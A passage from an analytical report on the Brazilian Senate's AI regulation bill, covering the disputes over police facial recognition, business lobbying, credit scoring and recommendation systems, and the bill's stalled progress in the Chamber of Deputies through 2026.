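Even a perfect right to review would have helped the Sergipe supporter only after police had led him away in front of a crowd. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) argues that every false match violates somebody's presumption of innocence and freedom of movement. The consequences can be worse if the software runs on an officer's body camera. Azevedo and colleagues warn that an officer who receives an alert may decide in an instant where to point a gun. They therefore reject the argument that training, supervision and human responsibility for errors would make police facial recognition acceptable. The software also searches the faces of thousands of spectators who trigger no alert and so have no decision to contest.

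An impact assessment could record the threshold for a police stop that Moreira had asked about, but the police force that wanted the cameras might well set that threshold. A stricter threshold would not resolve her objection that correct matches also contribute to mass imprisonment.

The duty to stop using a system whose risks remain too high is the best reply to the campaign, because an honest assessment could end a city's use of facial recognition without a national ban. But each city would need its own assessment, and the officials who bought the system could also be the ones who decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

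## Who pressed to weaken the bill, and what did legislators do?

Most of the pressure came from business associations, especially the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), the software association Abes and groups representing technology companies. Senators on the right also resisted the bill, and some economic ministries seem to have joined them in late 2024. Gomes, the rapporteur, gave way on civil liability, the preliminary assessment and most protections for workers, but refused to close the list of high-risk uses. The Senate passed the amended bill in December 2024. In the Chamber of Deputies, a new rapporteur was still drafting his report in June 2026.

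### Who spoke for business

On 3 May 2024, six days before the campaign and the coalition filed their own submission, 24 business associations wrote to the Senate committee. Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024) presents them as representatives of more than ten sectors and urges caution and debate. Rony Vainzof signed as the forum's executive secretary. He also spoke at the Senate's debate on 11 June as a consultant to Fecomercio-SP, São Paulo's commerce federation, and Marcelo Almeida spoke there for Abes.

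The hearing on self-regulation on 4 September was more one-sided. Senator Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair, had requested it, and none of the five guests represented the coalition. They included Christina Aires, a lawyer for CNI, and Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington-based trade group. When Aires spoke, she was happy that the others had already raised CNI's concerns, according to the Senado Federal's transcript.

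### The argument about cost

Almeida complained that the Chamber's earlier AI bill had ten articles and this one had 74. By his count, 95% of the text dealt with rights, duties and obligations and only 5% with innovation. He wanted a law of principles with more incentives for technology companies.

According to the Senado Federal's transcript of the June debate, Vainzof cited a 2021 forecast that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost €31 billion and could cut investment in AI by almost 20%. A small company using high-risk AI might pay more than €400,000 and lose 40% of its revenue.

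These numbers are weak evidence about Brazil because they come from a forecast made three years before the EU finished its law, and Vainzof gave no estimate for the Brazilian text. The figure for small companies also applies only to high-risk systems. A shop that uses AI to manage its stock would face far lower costs unless regulators added stock management to the list of high-risk uses.

The complaint about harmless systems was stronger. Aires described factory software in which machines communicate only with other machines and use no personal data. The draft then before the committee required a preliminary assessment even for this software. Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer at the September hearing, pointed out that both the developer and the company using a system would have to document the assessment and keep the record for five years. He expected nearly all software to contain AI soon, so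 a company might need a department for the paperwork.

Dora Kaufman, an AI specialist with no stated tie to industry, argued in June that expensive legal duties favour large companies, which already employ lawyers and engineers to handle them. In her view, a law meant to restrain powerful firms could therefore protect them from smaller rivals.

Paula Guedes replied for the coalition at the human rights committee's hearing on 3 December. According to the Senado Federal transcript, she argued that a risk-based law spares most systems the heavy duties. She recalled that products used to explode and injure people before Brazil had a consumer code, and that companies kept innovating after Congress passed one. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil had already praised the June draft for allowing lighter rules for new entrants.

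The consumer code is a good answer to the claim that regulation kills innovation, but it does not settle whether software like the factory's needed a preliminary assessment.

### Do existing laws already cover the harms?

Vainzof asked what current law failed to protect. He argued that the data protection law (LGPD) already covered discriminatory bias, that the consumer code dealt with poor transparency, and that both the code and the internet-rights law applied to AI errors. Prado extended the argument in September when he answered the public's questions about sexual deepfakes by saying that Brazilian law already prohibited them. He would rather have Congress regulate harmful uses than the technology as a whole.

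This argument fails for police facial recognition because the LGPD does not cover public security. It is stronger for other uses, but the laws Vainzof listed mostly help people after something has gone wrong. A rejected job applicant can sue for discrimination if they find out that software rejected them and can obtain evidence of bias. The bill would require the company to check for bias beforehand.

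The bill also does much of what Prado wanted, since it defines its prohibitions and high-risk list mainly by use. His objection applies to the duties that covered every system.

CNI also feared overlapping regulators. Aires doubted that one authority could have the staff or money to supervise the whole economy, and warned that competing companies could face different rules for the same product. She wanted the most specialised agency to take charge in each sector. Gomes moved a long way towards this in his June draft, which left regulated sectors to their own agencies and gave a central authority the job of coordinating them and supervising everyone else. Guedes defended the arrangement, so by December the two sides were close to agreement on it.

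### The attack on the chapter on rights

Lang asked the committee to delete articles 5 and 6, which contained the rights of affected people, and to place duties on the makers of high-risk systems instead. She argued that companies might have to collect more personal data to honour the rights. This can happen when, for example, a bank has to record applicants' race to check whether its software treats Black applicants worse.

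People can enforce a right of their own more easily than a company's duty, especially if the regulator is slow. Guedes told senators that the bill was based on rights as well as risks, and that this suited a country whose Constitution protects so many rights. Gomes kept the chapter on rights but narrowed several of them.

Vainzof wanted to remove one of these rights, the right to human participation in decisions. The June draft applied it to every system, but Vainzof pointed out that Gomes himself had accepted in his report that AI could not always be a mere aid to human decisions. Prado objected to "explainability", which the draft required but did not define. He also opposed publishing the conclusions of impact assessments, because attackers could learn a system's weaknesses from them. But a public summary can leave out technical details that would help an attacker, so this risk is a reason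 to edit the conclusions before publication rather than to keep them secret.

Ana Paula Bialer, a digital-law specialist, objected to large-scale deployment as one of the criteria for adding high-risk uses. She said almost all successful AI is large-scale, including customer-service software. But scale does matter, because a program that wrongs one person in a thousand harms ten people if 10,000 use it and 10,000 people if ten million do. Scale makes sense as one factor among several, but would be a poor test by itself.

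### Credit scoring and the Finance Ministry

Like business, Marcos Barbosa Pinto, the Finance Ministry's secretary for economic reforms, wanted a shorter high-risk list. In June he praised Gomes for leaving out credit scoring, which the coalition wanted restored.

Pinto argued that European consumers borrow at about 10% a year, so refusing someone a loan there almost denies them a basic right. Brazilians pay around 10% a month on average, which compounds to more than 200% a year, so he thought lenders in Brazil should perhaps refuse more often. He also wanted new lenders to compete with the large banks, and they would need algorithms to do so because they lack the banks' customer records. Regulators could add credit scoring to the list later.

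He accepted that algorithms discriminate by race and gender. His point about interest rates doesn't address this, because a biased score can also decide who gets the cheaper loans. In the same debate, Estela Aranha, a lawyer on the UN's AI advisory body, suggested a compromise that would require lenders to test their software for discrimination but spare them the other consequences of a high-risk label. She thought the added cost would be small in a sector that already spends heavily on regulation.

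### Facial recognition was a different fight

None of the business speakers in June or September asked for looser rules on police cameras, so industry lobbying explains the lighter duties on companies better than it explains the bill's biometric exceptions.

Gomes acknowledged in June that he had relaxed the rules on facial recognition for public security and criminal justice. He said he had tried to respect other laws that already authorised the technology, but he did not name them. Moreira had said a year earlier that no legislation gave the state the power to use it.

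The courts were more cautious. Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello of the National Council of Justice, which oversees the judiciary, told senators that, as far as he knew, the council's draft rules did not allow AI to identify fugitives by their faces. He cited the risk of convicting the wrong person. The Senate's exceptions let police search for fugitives this way.

Pablo Nunes, the coordinator of Panóptico, made the fullest case against the exceptions. His project had counted 17 wrongful detentions, mostly of Black people. He also said that thefts and robberies in Copacabana rose in 2019 while the police were using the cameras there. That rise doesn't support the claim that the cameras worked, though a rise in one district doesn't show that they failed.

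Zanatta asked senators to return to the idea of a moratorium, a softer demand than the permanent ban the campaign wanted. Pontes, usually sympathetic to industry, said facial recognition could count as high-risk for now because it made more mistakes with Black people. He expected the risk classification to drop as the software improved.

### From a vote "tomorrow" to a vote in December

On 11 June 2024 Gomes told the Senate that the committee would vote the next day and the full chamber a week later. Kaufman asked for more time, and Vainzof questioned whether passing a law by the end of the year was worth the risk. The vote did not take place. On 2 July the committee was still holding hearings, though its chair, Carlos Viana, said it was entering the final phase, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Viana then postponed a vote planned for July, Brasil de Fato reported.

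Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação* attributes the delays to an impasse with industry and big technology companies over the report. Aires partly confirmed this in September, when she welcomed the committee's pause to listen to different sectors. Ronaldo Lemos of ITS Rio also wanted wider participation. He said the Senate had published the submissions to its consultation only after a freedom of information request.

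Gomes presented a new version on 28 November. The researchers Jonas Valente and Helena Martins describe the changes in an opinion article for Brasil de Fato. The new text allowed simplified duties for more kinds of project, including those that encouraged innovation and those "in the public interest", a phrase that a government could apply to almost any system it buys. It also dropped most protections for workers, including human review of automated decisions about employees and measures against mass dismissals. CNI had wanted those protections removed, and Almeida had criticised them in June.

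Valente and Martins also report that the federal government, which had quietly supported Gomes, began to favour a weaker text in November. They link this to the economic and industry ministries joining the negotiations, "possibly" guided by business, though the role of business is their guess. Pinto's speech shows that the Finance Ministry had held its view on credit since at least June.

The committee was due to vote on 3 December, but members of both the opposition and the governing side disputed two points in the report. Gomes gave them 48 hours to respond. Viana said the vote would go ahead on 5 December with or without a consensus, and the committee voted that day. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December.

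### What happened to platform recommendation systems?

An intermediate draft classed the software that recommends posts and videos on online platforms as high-risk. The approved text does not, so platforms would have the extra duties for this software only if regulators added it to the high-risk list.

Platforms had a clear interest in the change. Valente and Martins report that the companies and allies of former president Jair Bolsonaro had targeted the duties on content that automated systems display or recommend. Brasil de Fato reports that Google and Meta opposed the bill. The final bargaining took place in the 48 hours before the committee vote.

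The removal was therefore probably a concession to the platforms and their allies in the Senate, but the evidence is circumstantial. Congresso em Foco does not identify the two disputed points, so recommendation systems may or may not have been one of them. It is also unclear which senator asked for the removal and whether anyone offered something in return. Opponents may have accepted the open list in exchange, since they had tried to close it and Gomes kept it. But the compromise he is known to have made over the list was the duty to justify additions.

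### Which changes can be traced to business?

The table compares what business speakers asked for with what Gomes did.

| Demand | Who made it | What Gomes did | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special liability rules for AI | Fecomercio-SP, Abes | Referred to existing law in his June draft | Strong: both groups acknowledged the change |
| No compulsory preliminary assessment of every system | Fecomercio-SP, CNI, Prado | Made it optional | Good: he cited economic freedom |
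| No regulation before a product reaches the market | CNI, Prado | Exempted earlier research, testing and development | The result matches the demand |
| No separate chapter of rights | ITI | Kept it, but limited several rights to high-risk systems | The result partly matches |
| Fewer protections for workers | CNI, Abes | Removed most of them | Critics blame lobbying |
| A closed high-risk list | CNI | Refused | None |
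| Copyright left to other laws | Abes | Kept rules on it | None |

Liability is the clearest case of legislators responding to pressure. Almeida told Gomes in public that he had listened to Abes's criticism, and Vainzof said Fecomercio-SP had requested the change. Gomes said it avoided a sensitive dispute with organised sectors and made the regulation lighter. For the other changes, a match between what groups demanded and what the bill adopted is weaker evidence of influence, because senators and officials could have reached the same view on their own. Two days before the committee vote, Guedes told senators that lobbying by big technology companies and industry had caused the bill's setbacks, though she still thought the text contained the necessary minimum.

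Business did not get everything it wanted, and in December 2024 it was still campaigning on copyright, which decides whether companies must pay for the books, music and journalism they use to train AI. Brasscom's *Nota Multissetorial* (2024), a joint note in favour of "balanced" copyright rules, lists associations of start-ups and data centres alongside garlic growers and natural rubber producers. The list probably reflects Brasscom's ability to organise more than it shows who would have to pay, since garlic growers are unlikely to train language models.

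### The bill in the Chamber

The Chamber set up a special committee on AI, with Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as the bill's rapporteur. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) studied the committee's work from 20 May to 30 September 2025, looking at who proposed the hearings, who took part and which subjects dominated.

In November 2025 Ribeiro argued that the Senate's rules on facial recognition were too restrictive. The campaign and the coalition answered him in December. The coalition had argued in August that the same rules would legalise much of what the police already did.

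Ribeiro's reading also has some basis, because no exception clearly allows police to scan crowds for suspects in minor offences without a warrant. A chamber that accepted Ribeiro's view would have to widen the exceptions or loosen their conditions, and either change would move the bill further from the ban Moreira has argued for. Coalition members do not all describe the alternative in the same way. André Fernandes told Brasil de Fato before the Senate vote that the technology should be limited to cases with a legal basis and a court's authorisation, which would be stricter than the Senate's text but less than a total ban.

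The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote in June 2026. Ribeiro's report was unfinished, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. He had a practical reason to do so, since if deputies amend the bill, it returns to the Senate, which can reject their changes and restore its own wording.

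The delay left the bill waiting until after the October elections. Ribeiro was still its rapporteur on 25 August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported that he was keeping it on his agenda during the campaign. He described the digital economy as an opportunity Brazil must not miss. It is unclear whether the Chamber took the bill up again in November. Moreira has made no known public statement on Ribeiro's plans, and she has no Chamber text to respond to until he publishes his report.
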